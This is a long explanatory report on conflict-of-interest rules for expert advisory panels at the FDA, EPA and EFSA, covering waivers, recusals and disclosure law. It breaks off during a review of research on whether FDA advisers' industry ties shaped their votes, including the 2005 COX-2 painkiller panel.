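# Conflict-of-interest rules for science advisory panels at the FDA, the EPA and EFSA

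## What is a science advisory panel, and what counts as a conflict of interest on one?

A science advisory panel is a group of outside experts who advise a regulator on scientific questions but do not make its decisions. Most members have other jobs, and some have worked for, or taken research money from, the companies whose products the regulator controls. Such ties are hard to avoid. In *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, Williams (2009) told the US Congress that many people want panels free of conflicts, while others point out that the leading experts in a field are often involved in the activities on which the agency wants advice. Agencies use conflict-of-interest rules to decide which experts may serve, what they must declare, and when someone with a stake in the outcome may still take part.

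The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates foods, drugs, vaccines and other biological products, medical devices and tobacco. It has about 30 advisory panels, called advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. The panels meet in public, often to consider one company's application to sell one product. Members may hear from the company and the public and discuss the data. They often vote on a question such as whether the FDA should approve a drug. Each of the two panels that review opioid painkillers has eleven core voting members, one of whom represents consumers.

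The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes rules on air and water pollution, hazardous waste and toxic substances. One EPA staff office runs two panels, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which review the science that the agency uses or proposes to use as the basis for regulations. Congress set a minimum of nine members for the board in the U.S. Code's *Science Advisory Board* section. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* reports that the board has about 45 members under its 2023 charter. The board more often reviews evidence for a rule covering a whole industry, while an FDA panel often reviews one manufacturer's product, so it is harder to link an EPA board member's ties to a single party that would gain or lose.

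The European Union set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after a series of food crises, to assess risks in food and animal feed. Its experts join scientific panels through an open selection procedure. A working group usually drafts each assessment, the panel debates the draft and adopts it by majority, and EFSA records any minority opinion.

### Who decides

These panels advise but do not make the decision. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a federal panel's function "should be advisory only", and the official or agency concerned decides the matter. Williams noted that the FDA Commissioner typically follows a panel's recommendation but may disregard it.

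In Europe the separation goes further, because EFSA has no power to authorise anything. When a company wants to market a genetically modified crop, EFSA evaluates its safety, then the European Commission and the member states decide whether to allow it. Food Safety News' *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014) describes this arrangement, which also applies to pesticides, food packaging and feed additives. Evaluating safety is called risk assessment, and deciding what to allow is called risk management. The two sides still talk a good deal. According to EFSA's *EU institutions and agencies*, the Commission's health and food department has a place on EFSA's Management Board, and its officials regularly attend scientific meetings as observers.

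How much harm a biased adviser can do depends partly on how freely the decision-maker can overrule the advice. A lawyer writing in Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) recalls having called agreement with the clean-air panel "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for an EPA rule to survive in court. This is one practitioner's view, and a strong one, but if it is even roughly right, the panel has considerable influence over the decision. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) proposes a standard for members that varies with the panel's role and with how well the decision-maker can discount or offset their bias. The report was written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

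### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which describes a conflict of interest as conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Thompson's examples of primary interests are a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and his example of a secondary interest is financial gain (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). On an advisory panel, the primary interest is sound advice to the regulator, and secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends or colleagues.

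In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, revised the definition of a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not the influence occurs. A panel member who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when the panel reviews that company's drug, even if the shares don't affect her vote.

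Scientists sometimes take offence at being judged by their circumstances despite a long record of honest work, and their objection has some merit. The committee gave mostly practical reasons for judging them this way. Nobody can reliably read another person's motives, and a serious attempt would require slow, intrusive inquiries into people's private lives. People can also be influenced without noticing, so even a sincere denial is weak evidence. Judging the advice instead of the adviser's finances is difficult because many of the people affected by a decision can't evaluate it, and those who can may only manage it after the harm has occurred. Many scientific judgments are close calls, where a competent person could defend either answer. If the shareholder on the drug panel votes to approve, the vote could reflect bias or a good drug.

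A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, but it may be harmful even if the advice was right. The National Academies committee said conflict rules should sustain public confidence in a panel's judgment as well as protect that judgment, and people may reasonably distrust even a correct recommendation from a panel of shareholders.

The rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, and because it is the main means by which companies influence researchers. A drug company can pay a consultant but can't award her a prestigious scientific prize. The committee didn't think money was more corrupting than other motives, though it cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions. Whether a scientist's public stand on the question should also count as an "intellectual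 conflict" is a separate dispute.

US agencies distinguish financial conflicts from "appearance issues", although the committee advised against separating "actual" conflicts from "apparent" ones. It reasoned that every conflict is a matter of how a situation looks to people who can't see the member's motive. In the US, a criminal statute covers financial conflicts. Ethics regulations cover appearance issues, such as a close relationship with one of the parties, and the test is whether a reasonable person would question the member's impartiality.

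### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, and both the FDA and the EPA work under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) reports that many citizens and members of Congress at the time thought federal panels duplicated one another, lacked adequate oversight and too often met behind closed doors. The Act covers nearly any group that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. It exempts groups made up entirely of permanent federal employees, and panels that the National Academy of Sciences creates.

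In 2025 the FDA held five meetings of what it calls "expert panels", roundtables of outside scientists who offer recommendations for regulatory action. FDA officials told GAO that these panels differ from advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them.

For panels covered by the Act, Congress set two guidelines on membership and independence. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done. There must also be provisions to keep special interests and the appointing authority (the official who picks the members) from inappropriately influencing the advice. Screening members' finances helps against special interests but not against the appointing authority, who can still pick people with no shares for the answer they will give. At the EPA, successive administrations have replaced panel members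 wholesale. A Foley Hoag lawyer finds it easy to read this as each administration choosing members who will give the advice it wants, but wonders whether the current one is instead trying to deny that there is an objective scientific reality, a conclusion the lawyer admits would be cynical.

Enforcement of these guidelines is weak. Congress addressed them to its own committees when they write laws creating panels, and told the President and agency heads to follow them "to the extent they are applicable". As the National Academies have pointed out, it never defined that extent. Anyone who thinks a panel is unbalanced also can't count on a court to correct it, because judges have disagreed about whether courts can apply the balance requirement at all. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), Judge N. Randy Smith, writing for the federal appeals court in the western states,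 held that the court could not review the requirement as applied to trade panels. In an earlier case about a food-safety panel, *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, a judge had concluded that Congress meant to constrain executive discretion and gave courts a standard for judging it.

### The criminal statute

A much stricter law covers members' financial interests. Section 208(a) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1962, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part in certain government business that affects his or her own finances.

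- The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch, including a special government employee.
- He or she takes part "personally and substantially". Giving advice or making a recommendation is enough, so a panel member can't plead that the agency took the final decision.
- The business is a "particular matter", such as an application, a contract or a claim.
- The person knows that he or she, or someone whose interests the law imputes to him or her, has a financial interest in it.

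An imputed interest is someone else's interest that the law counts as the member's own. Congress listed whose interests count: a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation in which the member is an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, and any person or organisation with whom the member is negotiating or has arranged a future job. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, adds in its guide *18 U.S.C. § 208* that there must be a close causal link between the government matter and the financial interest.

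Suppose a cardiologist employed by a university joins an FDA panel on a new heart drug. Her husband's shares in the manufacturer count as her financial interest, and so does the university's patent on the drug, because she works there. Her adult son's shares don't count, since Congress listed only minor children. If she stopped consulting for the manufacturer two years ago and is owed nothing, that work would not normally give her a present financial interest, though it might well raise an appearance issue. A prosecutor would not have to show that any interest changed her advice, so the statute fits the definition of conflict as risk.

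Congress allowed some exceptions to this prohibition. The official who appoints the member can waive it in writing, based on the size of the interest or the need for the member's services. The Office of Government Ethics can also issue regulations that exempt interests it considers too remote or too inconsequential to matter.

### Special government employees and representative members

Section 208(a) applies to employees, so whether it covers panel members depends on how the agency appoints them. A special government employee works for the government temporarily, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *Advisory Committee Members* that committee members with this status give their own best judgment on behalf of the government, which expects that judgment to be free from conflicts of interest. FDA panel members are generally special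 government employees, as are most members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board.

A representative member speaks for a group, such as drug manufacturers, farmers or consumers. Everyone present knows that the member favors that group, and screening for that bias would defeat the purpose of the seat. In a regulation that Williams quotes, the FDA reasoned that a representative's financial interest in the group is "irrelevant to the services which the Government expects". A toxicologist who consults for a pesticide maker might be barred from a panel as an independent expert but allowed to sit on it as the industry's representative.

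The arrangement works only if agencies use the labels honestly, and some did not. In 2004, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* described agencies that had appointed scientists as "representatives" of their own fields of expertise, which exempted them from conflict review. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that a field of expertise is not a group with interests to represent, and clarified its guidance. Four years later, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* found signs in the appointment data that some agencies might still be making such appointments. These categories come from US law; EFSA screens its experts under its own rules.

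### What an agency can do about a conflict

Nearly all conflict-of-interest checks start with the declaration of interests, a form on which an expert lists jobs, shares, consultancies, grants and other ties. Before each meeting, FDA panel members report the current interests that they, their spouses, dependent children and business partners have in the topic, along with other relationships that could appear to be conflicts. They also list any work as an expert witness on the topic in the past twelve months. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check it against other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant.

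An agency can also refuse to appoint a person, either before or after they fill in the form. Such exclusions usually apply to whole categories of people. In June 2010, President Obama directed agencies to make no new appointments of federally registered lobbyists to advisory panels, regardless of the topic or the individual lobbyist's merits. His memorandum appears as a note to the Act in the U.S. Code.

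A cooling-off period bars someone from a panel for a fixed time after a conflicting relationship ends. Under a two-year rule, for instance, a chemist who stopped consulting for a food company in March 2025 could join a panel on its products in March 2027. A fixed period is simple to apply but somewhat arbitrary near the cutoff. The FDA's guidance on appearance issues gives staff more discretion. They may decide that a relationship more than a year old could still lead someone to question a member's impartiality.

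Recusal is narrower because the expert stays on the panel and misses only one meeting or question, either by choice or because the agency requires it. GAO counted 496 invitations to members and 15 recusals, about 3 percent, across 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid panels between June 2018 and May 2025.

If the agency decides it needs a conflicted member, it can also issue a waiver, a written decision that lets the person take part and gives the reasons. It did so once in those 17 meetings. In January 2025 a panel reviewed an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc, and one member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA judged that the member's expertise was necessary and that the holding, less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate, was too small to matter. It published the waiver before the meeting and explained it aloud at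 the start. For appearance issues, the FDA can instead grant an equivalent called an appearance authorization. It granted seven for the same meetings but does not publish the details, because its officials read the federal ethics regulations as generally forbidding it.

Finally, an agency can let someone take part in a panel's discussion without voting. The FDA's opioid panels may each include one non-voting member who represents industry and whom the conflict rules do not cover. In April 2025 the FDA Commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust, but Congress requires a representative of drug manufacturers on certain drug panels. The FDA can also invite an expert with a conflict to be a guest speaker without a waiver, provided the speaker acknowledges the interest for the transcript.

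## How does the FDA decide whether a conflicted adviser may take part?

The FDA checks its advisers for conflicts of interest before every meeting, because a member with no conflict when the panel reviews one company's drug may have one when it reviews a competitor's. Staff first work out whether the meeting could affect anything the member has a stake in. If it could, and no exemption covers the stake, they either exclude the member or justify in writing why the member should take part.

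### Which interests count

The criminal statute applies only to a "particular matter", so staff first consider the meeting's topic. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 2640—Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) limits the term to matters that focus on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. This includes a regulation for meat-packing plants but not a change to health and safety rules for every employer in the United States.

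Most FDA panel meetings qualify. In staff guidance it has since withdrawn, the FDA (2008) described one that did not, a Risk Communication Advisory Committee meeting on hypothetical communication problems and a draft template for press releases about recalls of any product the agency regulates. Every member may speak and vote at such a meeting, whatever shares they own.

If a meeting does qualify, staff were to list the companies it could affect, under the 2008 guidance. These usually include the product's sponsor (the company applying for approval) and the makers of closely competing products. Each invited member received the list along with Form 3410, the confidential declaration of interests. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the FDA's Office of Ethics and Integrity reviews the completed forms, then works with staff from the drug center on how to handle any conflict.

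An interest counts only if the meeting would have a "direct and predictable effect" on it. This requires a close causal link and a real, not speculative, possibility of gain or loss. The size of the gain or loss doesn't matter at this stage.

The regulation gives the example of a university researcher on a panel reviewing a heart-rhythm device made by Alpha Medical. Alpha also has a contract with her university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. She may take part, because nothing suggests that the panel's view of the heart device will affect the dialysis contract. If the panel were reviewing the dialysis device, she would have a conflict, because the contract obliges the university to do further tests on any problems the panel raises. This would be true even if her own salary stayed the same, because the law counts her employer's interest as hers.

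This is a narrow view of self-interest. A university with one contract from Alpha may want another, and one of its researchers might worry that helping to block the heart device could hurt the university's chances. The financial rules don't cover such worries, which fall under the separate rules on appearances.

### Exemptions for small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics exempts by regulation some interests that meet the test of direct effect but are too small to be a concern. Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any value. Shares in a company that is a party to the matter, such as the drug's sponsor, are exempt up to $15,000. The office raised that limit from $5,000 (Federal Register, 2002).

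The same rule, summarised in the Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002), added an exemption for sector funds, which concentrate on one industry. A panel member may own up to $50,000 in pharmaceutical funds, counting the holdings of a spouse and minor children, and still judge a drug company's product. The rule also added an exemption for up to $25,000 in shares of a company that the matter affects but that isn't a party to it, such as a competitor.

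Other exemptions don't involve investments. One covers doctors who prescribe the product under review or whose hospitals use it. Without it, the FDA would struggle to put practising doctors on its panels.

### Recusal or a waiver

A member whose interest remains after these steps has a disqualifying financial interest. Staff can then recuse her or accept her decision to withdraw, with or without finding a replacement. To let her take part, they need a waiver under one of two provisions of the criminal statute.

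Under section 208(b)(1), the official must find that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the member's work for the government. Under section 208(b)(3), which applies to special government employees on advisory panels, the official must certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA used the (b)(1) test for regular government employees, such as a scientist on loan from another federal agency, and the (b)(3) test for special government employees.

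Under the need test, the FDA can accept a larger conflict from an expert who is harder to replace. The only specialist in an uncommon disease might qualify despite a large consulting contract, while a statistician with a modest shareholding might not, because the FDA could find another statistician. Officials may consider the type and value of the interest, whose interest it is, how far the panel's actions could affect it, how unusual the member's qualifications are, and how hard it would be to find a similar expert without a conflict. The regulation doesn't specify how to weigh scarce expertise against the size of a financial interest, so two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same facts.

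### Appearance issues

A member with no disqualifying financial interest can still have an appearance issue under 5 CFR 2635.502 if a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts would question her impartiality. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), a draft that the agency has never finalized, explains how staff apply this rule.

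The regulation covers more people than the criminal statute does and reaches further into the past. The cardiologist whose adult son owns shares in the manufacturer has no financial conflict because of those shares, but they may raise an appearance issue if he lives with her. Any consulting she did for the manufacturer in the past 12 months would also raise one, even if the company owes her nothing. Consulting that ended two years ago generally wouldn't, unless the relationship was long and lucrative or she had worked on the drug itself.

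Running an institution can also create an appearance issue. In one of the FDA's examples, a medical school dean's university has a multi-year grant from the sponsor for work unrelated to the product under review. Even if the dean receives none of the money, the FDA considers that a reasonable person could question her impartiality, and it would have to authorise her participation.

To grant an appearance authorization, the agency must decide that the government's interest in having the member outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of its work. The regulation lists six factors:

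- the nature of the relationship
- the effect of the matter on the finances of the person involved in it
- the importance of the member's role
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of finding another expert
- changes to the member's duties that would reduce the concern

In the dean's case, staff would ask whether the university relies mainly on this grant, whether the sponsor has many other products, and whether other people with her expertise have worse conflicts. They could also let her join the discussion without voting, or allow her only to give a presentation and answer questions about it.

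These factors give the agency considerable discretion, and some have little to do with bias. The FDA is less willing to authorise a member when the topic is likely to attract public attention or lawsuits. That may protect confidence in the panel, but controversy does not make the dean more biased. The FDA also treats the panel's advisory role as a possible reason to let a member take part, because the agency makes the final decision. But a conflicted member can break the criminal statute just by giving advice.

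### Publishing the waiver

Federal agencies generally have to make waivers for financial conflicts of interest available to the public. Section 712 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, also sets a deadline for the FDA. The agency must post the type, nature and size of the member's interest, and its reasons for the waiver, on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. If it learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post these details as soon as practicable, and no later than the day of the meeting. The same information goes into the transcript.

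Under the FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014), a member who wants a waiver must first acknowledge that the agency will publish the financial interest, and anyone who refuses can't take part. The published form names the company and identifies it as the sponsor or a competitor, unless the name would reveal confidential commercial information. It also gives the interest's value as a range. The sample ranges go up to $25,001 to $50,000 for a member's personal interests and "over $300,000" for an employer's.

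The public therefore learns of a waiver while there is still time to object. But Section 712 provides no procedure for doing so, and the FDA can go ahead with the meeting even if people object.

### Congress tightens the rules, then loosens them

The present rules are less strict than those of 2008 to 2012. In a 1997 law on panels for new drugs, Congress allowed a waiver only where the panel needed one to get "essential expertise". In 2000 the FDA wrote its own waiver criteria, a set of tables that varied with the type of interest, the member's level of involvement and the kind of meeting. Its offices had difficulty getting consistent results from them.

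The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 extended the essential-expertise test to all FDA panels. It also required the agency to review candidates' finances before appointing them, so that fewer would need waivers later, and capped the number of waivers.

Accounts of the cap differ. GAO's audit describes it as a maximum share of places at meetings, 95 percent in fiscal 2008 and 75 percent in fiscal 2012. That cap would hardly have restrained the FDA, which could have given waivers to 19 of every 20 members in the first year. The 2007 text published by the US Government Publishing Office instead ties the cap to the FDA's waiver rate in fiscal 2007, which was the number of waivers granted for that year's meetings divided by the number of places members filled at them. The cap was 95 percent of that rate in fiscal 2008 and fell by five percentage points a year to 75 percent of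 it in fiscal 2012, so the law never required a cut of more than a quarter. If the FDA had granted waivers for 20 percent of places in 2007, for example, it could have granted them for 19 percent in 2008 and 15 percent in 2012.

The FDA's guidance of August 2008 went further than Congress had. It turned the legal tests into an algorithm with eleven numbered steps (the agency described it as having ten). Steps 1 to 6 established whether the member had a disqualifying interest, as described above. The later steps determined whether the FDA would consider a waiver.

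At step 7, staff excluded members whose conflicts the FDA considered too serious to waive. These members included scientists leading a sponsor-funded study of the product under review, or a company-funded study of a competing product for the same condition. Staff also excluded the heads of departments running such studies if they drew salary support from the study, advised on its design or reviewed its data.

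Step 8 set a $50,000 ceiling on the combined disqualifying interests of the member, spouse and minor children. A member above it ordinarily could not take part, however much the panel needed her, though the FDA Commissioner could make an exception. Staff counted multi-year contracts at their annual value, so a five-year consulting contract worth $100,000 counted as $20,000. Under the Federal Register's *Guidance for the Public, FDA Advisory Committee Members, and FDA Staff* (2008), the ceiling did not apply to interests that the law imputes to a member from an employer. A professor with $60,000 of the sponsor's stock would normally have been excluded, but one whose university had a $2 million contract with the sponsor could have applied for a waiver, provided she had no role in the research that step 7 ruled out.

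At step 9, staff had to show that the panel needed the member's expertise. They had to show more than inconvenience, but not that the panel could not work without her. In most cases they were supposed to document a search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts. They then applied the section 208 test at step 10 and checked at step 11 that one more waiver would not exceed the cap.

The guidance applied to meetings from 3 December 2008. In studies that GAO reviewed, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) and James Cooper and Joseph Golec (2019) found that waivers on drug panels became less frequent between 1997 and the early 2010s. They associated the decrease since late 2008 with the 2007 Act and its cap on waivers. But the $50,000 ceiling and the tougher expertise test were introduced at almost the same time. The FDA expected those two policies to keep waivers within the cap, so it is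 hard to say how much the cap reduced them on its own.

Congress changed direction with the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which removed the cap and the essential-expertise test from 1 October 2012. The cap's schedule ended with the fiscal year on 30 September, so repealing it mostly prevented a renewal. Removing the expertise test was the bigger legal change, because it left the FDA with only the more flexible tests in section 208. Congress also told the agency to ask for nominations at least every 180 days from groups that include product developers, and to make sure its guidance gave it "appropriate access to needed scientific expertise".

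The 2008 guidance stayed on the FDA's website for several more years. The agency withdrew it in 2019, intending to update it for the 2012 law and other changes in policy.

### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's March 2026 audit found that the FDA had still not published a replacement. Officials said in July 2025 that they had a draft under review but gave no release date. The FDA must still follow section 208, but outsiders can't tell whether it also applies the $50,000 ceiling or requires a search for someone with fewer conflicts.

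GAO considers the FDA more than 13 years late with guidance that Congress required in 2012. That requirement is narrower than the gap GAO found. Section 712 requires the FDA to explain how it reviews interests that members disclose but that do not disqualify them. For disqualifying interests, it requires the FDA to review its guidance at least every five years and update it as necessary. A lawyer could argue that the FDA has no express duty to publish a new algorithm for waivers. Still, the FDA's decisions are harder to check now that it no longer publishes a method, as it once did with an 11-step one.

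GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the guidance, publish the method it uses in the meantime, and explain how it screens guest speakers. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed. GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

The audit also counted decisions, mainly from the annual reports that section 712 requires the FDA to send to Congress. The table below compares the opioid panels (June 2018 to May 2025) with the other drug panels (June 2018 to September 2024). The percentages are shares of invitations.

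| Panels | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid panels | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Oncology panel | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| The 16 other drug panels | 81 | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |
| All drug panels except opioids | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |

The oncology panel received about a quarter of the invitations outside the opioid panels but accounted for nearly half of both the recusals and the waivers. The FDA found more conflicts in oncology, perhaps because so many cancer specialists work with drug companies. Once it found a conflict, it doesn't seem to have been more lenient with cancer specialists. It granted about four waivers for every ten recusals, both in oncology and on the 16 other panels.

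Three smaller panels had higher waiver rates than oncology. The FDA granted six waivers for 104 invitations to the gastrointestinal panel and five for 82 invitations to the pharmacy compounding panel, about 6 percent each. It granted four waivers for 92 invitations to the panel on nervous system drugs, or 4.3 percent. With numbers this small, one or two experts who needed waivers for several meetings could account for the difference.

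A low recusal rate may mean that the FDA's experts have few conflicts, that staff avoid inviting people with obvious ties, or that the process misses some conflicts. The rate includes both members who withdrew voluntarily and those the agency excluded. It does not include members whose holdings fell under an exemption, since they attend as usual.

The FDA grants members of drug panels more appearance authorizations than waivers. For the opioid panels, it granted seven authorizations, about 1.4 percent of invitations, and one waiver. Between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2024, it granted 123 authorizations across the agency, 87 of them to members of drug panels. Those panels received 51 waivers over roughly the same period. Because the FDA publishes its reasons only for waivers, the public can't read why it accepted most of the members it allowed to take part despite a conflict or an appearance issue.

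### The waiver of January 2025

The only waiver on the opioid panels shows how the tests work in practice. The FDA granted it to the member who owned stock in two competitors of the company applying to sell the slipped-disc injection.

An application from one company is plainly a particular matter. The FDA's decision could affect the two competitors, because approval might bring them a new rival. If the stock influenced the member at all, it probably gave the member a reason to oppose the injection, so the applicant might well want the member recused.

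The member needed a waiver because the stock was worth between $25,000 and $50,000, and the exemption for shares in companies that aren't parties to the matter stops at $25,000. The holding would have been within the $50,000 ceiling in the withdrawn guidance. The FDA justified the waiver by citing its need for the member's expertise and the small size of the holding. The second reason, as GAO reports it, uses the language of section 208(b)(1), which the 2008 guidance had reserved for regular government employees. GAO doesn't report whether the member was one.

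The member's $25,000 of stock was less than 5 percent of their investments outside real estate, so those investments must have totaled more than $500,000. Comparing the stock with the size of the portfolio is a reasonable way to judge temptation, since losing a few thousand dollars matters less to someone with a large portfolio. It also makes waivers easier for wealthy experts to get. The same stock would be an eighth of the savings of a younger researcher with $200,000, and the FDA might see her as the greater risk.

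The expertise ground is harder to assess because GAO's account doesn't describe any search for a specialist without a conflict, and the FDA no longer has public guidance that calls for such a search. The agency posted the waiver on 23 December 2024, 18 days before the meeting and three days ahead of the deadline.

### Industry seats, expert panels and new members

None of these tests apply to a panel's non-voting industry representative, who can work for a drug company and own its shares. On drug panels, though, the law bars a representative who is directly affected by the matter before the panel, so a sponsor's employee can't hold the seat when the panel reviews that sponsor's product.

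FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wanted to reduce perceived industry influence with his April 2025 plan to remove these representatives. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, an article for the trade publication BioSpace, that industry representatives may still attend meetings but will not have a seat on the panel. The change can't directly alter votes, because the representatives couldn't vote. It also doesn't change the voting members' shares and contracts. Its main effect is on the discussion, where everyone already knew that the representative spoke for industry.

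Kristina Capiak of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, also quoted in the article, thinks that limits on people with industry ties "may have reduced access to specialized expertise", but she gives no figures. No FDA panel reviewed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Capiak suggests the stricter line on conflicts as one possible reason and turnover among the agency's leaders as another. The drug center was on its fifth head in 16 months, and that turnover alone could have disrupted the meetings.

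Section 712 applies only to panels under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If the FDA is right that its 2025 "expert panels" fall outside that Act, it doesn't have to publish waivers for the people on them. Section 208 could still apply to anyone the agency appoints as a special government employee, because it depends on a person's employment, not the type of panel. GAO left the expert panels out of its audit, so its figures don't show how many participants had conflicts or what the FDA did about them.

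On 30 September 2026 the agency announced a nationwide effort to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for its regular panels. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), a law firm's summary published on 2 November, explains that scientists nominated by 30 November will get first consideration for voting seats. Consumer organisations have until 16 November to nominate candidates or ask to take part in the selection. The summary reports no appointments.

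## Have industry ties changed how FDA advisers vote?

Critics most often cite a meeting in February 2005, when the FDA asked 32 advisers what to do about the painkillers Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex. All three were COX-2 inhibitors, which drug companies had developed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx the previous September because of its risks to the heart, and later studies linked Pfizer's Bextra and Celebrex to the same risks. The panel agreed that all three drugs could cause heart attacks and strokes. Lenzer (2005) reported in *FDA advisers warn* that the panel asked for "black box" warnings, the FDA's strongest, but did not recommend a ban.

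A week after the vote, the New York Times reported that ten of the advisers had recently worked for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was applying to sell a similar drug. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that often criticises the FDA and the drug industry, had found the ties in medical journals and other public records. The table shows the votes for and against each drug, using figures from California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*, a news summary from the time. The Celebrex split is calculated from the ten members' total of 28 favourable votes out of 30.

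| Drug | Whole panel | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, 2 abstained | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstained |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten advisers who had industry ties, the panel would have voted to take Bextra off the market and to keep Vioxx off it. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* gives the same counts for both drugs.

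Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. If ties had nothing to do with votes, the ten members with ties would be like any ten drawn at random from the 32, and such a draw would include nine or more of the 17 Vioxx supporters only about six times in a thousand. But the pattern could have causes other than money.

Some panel members thought the panel had split between doctors who treated arthritis patients and members more concerned with drug safety in general, according to California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA's COX-2 Inhibitor Panel's Financial Ties to Industry*. The panel included members of two standing committees, one on arthritis drugs and one on drug safety. On Bextra and Vioxx together, the arthritis members cast 13 of their 14 votes for the drugs (93 percent) and the drug-safety members cast 7 of 19 (37 percent). Members with industry ties cast 18 of 20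 votes for the drugs (90 percent) and everyone else cast 16 of 42 (38 percent), leaving out abstentions. A member's specialty therefore predicted the vote about as well as industry ties did.

The two explanations probably overlap, because companies that sell arthritis drugs have good reason to hire arthritis specialists. Only seven members of the arthritis committee voted, so at least three of the ten voters with ties came from elsewhere, and committee membership can't explain the whole pattern. But doctors outside the committee can also treat patients in pain. John Farrar, a neurologist who had research money from Pfizer, thought the real difference was between physicians who deal with patients and those who deal mainly with safety.

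CSPI's count also combined ties to three companies. A member who had consulted for Merck and voted to keep Bextra was helping Merck's rival, or perhaps protecting the whole class of drugs, including Vioxx. Eight of the ten said their ties hadn't influenced them, and the other two declined to comment.

The FDA increased suspicion by not announcing the advisers' ties. Before each session, an official read a statement saying that the topics were "issues of broad applicability", with no product up for approval, and that this mitigated any conflicts. The panel's chair, Alastair Wood, said afterwards that the agency should have disclosed the ties. Senator Chuck Grassley called the votes "justly or unjustly, tainted".

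### Ties to the sponsor and ties to its competitors

Votes at a single meeting can't separate the effect of money from that of specialty, so researchers have compared votes across many meetings. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of all 221 FDA drug-panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie then worked for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. Advisers disclosed a conflict in 28 percent of their appearances. The team analysed votes from the 76 meetings at which the panel had answered a yes-or-no question about a specific product. The painkiller meeting fell outside the study period, and the FDA had in any case classed it as a general discussion.

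One of the team's tests removed the conflicted members' votes, as CSPI's count had. Across 43 meetings with at least one conflicted voter, this made the result less favourable to the drug at 31, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. The article's discussion section gives the direction the other way round, but the counts are clear. Removing the votes never reversed the result, so the Vioxx and Bextra votes look unusual.

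The 31-to-8 split is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because Lurie's team measured the margin in votes and included unanimous meetings. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug, removing any member shrinks the margin, whether or not that member has industry ties.

A better test leaves out unanimous votes and compares members at the same meeting. The team calculated a relative risk, which is the share of conflicted members who voted for the drug divided by the share of other members who did. A value of 1 means no difference.

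- For any conflict it was 1.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.17.
- For ties to a competitor of the sponsor it was 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28).
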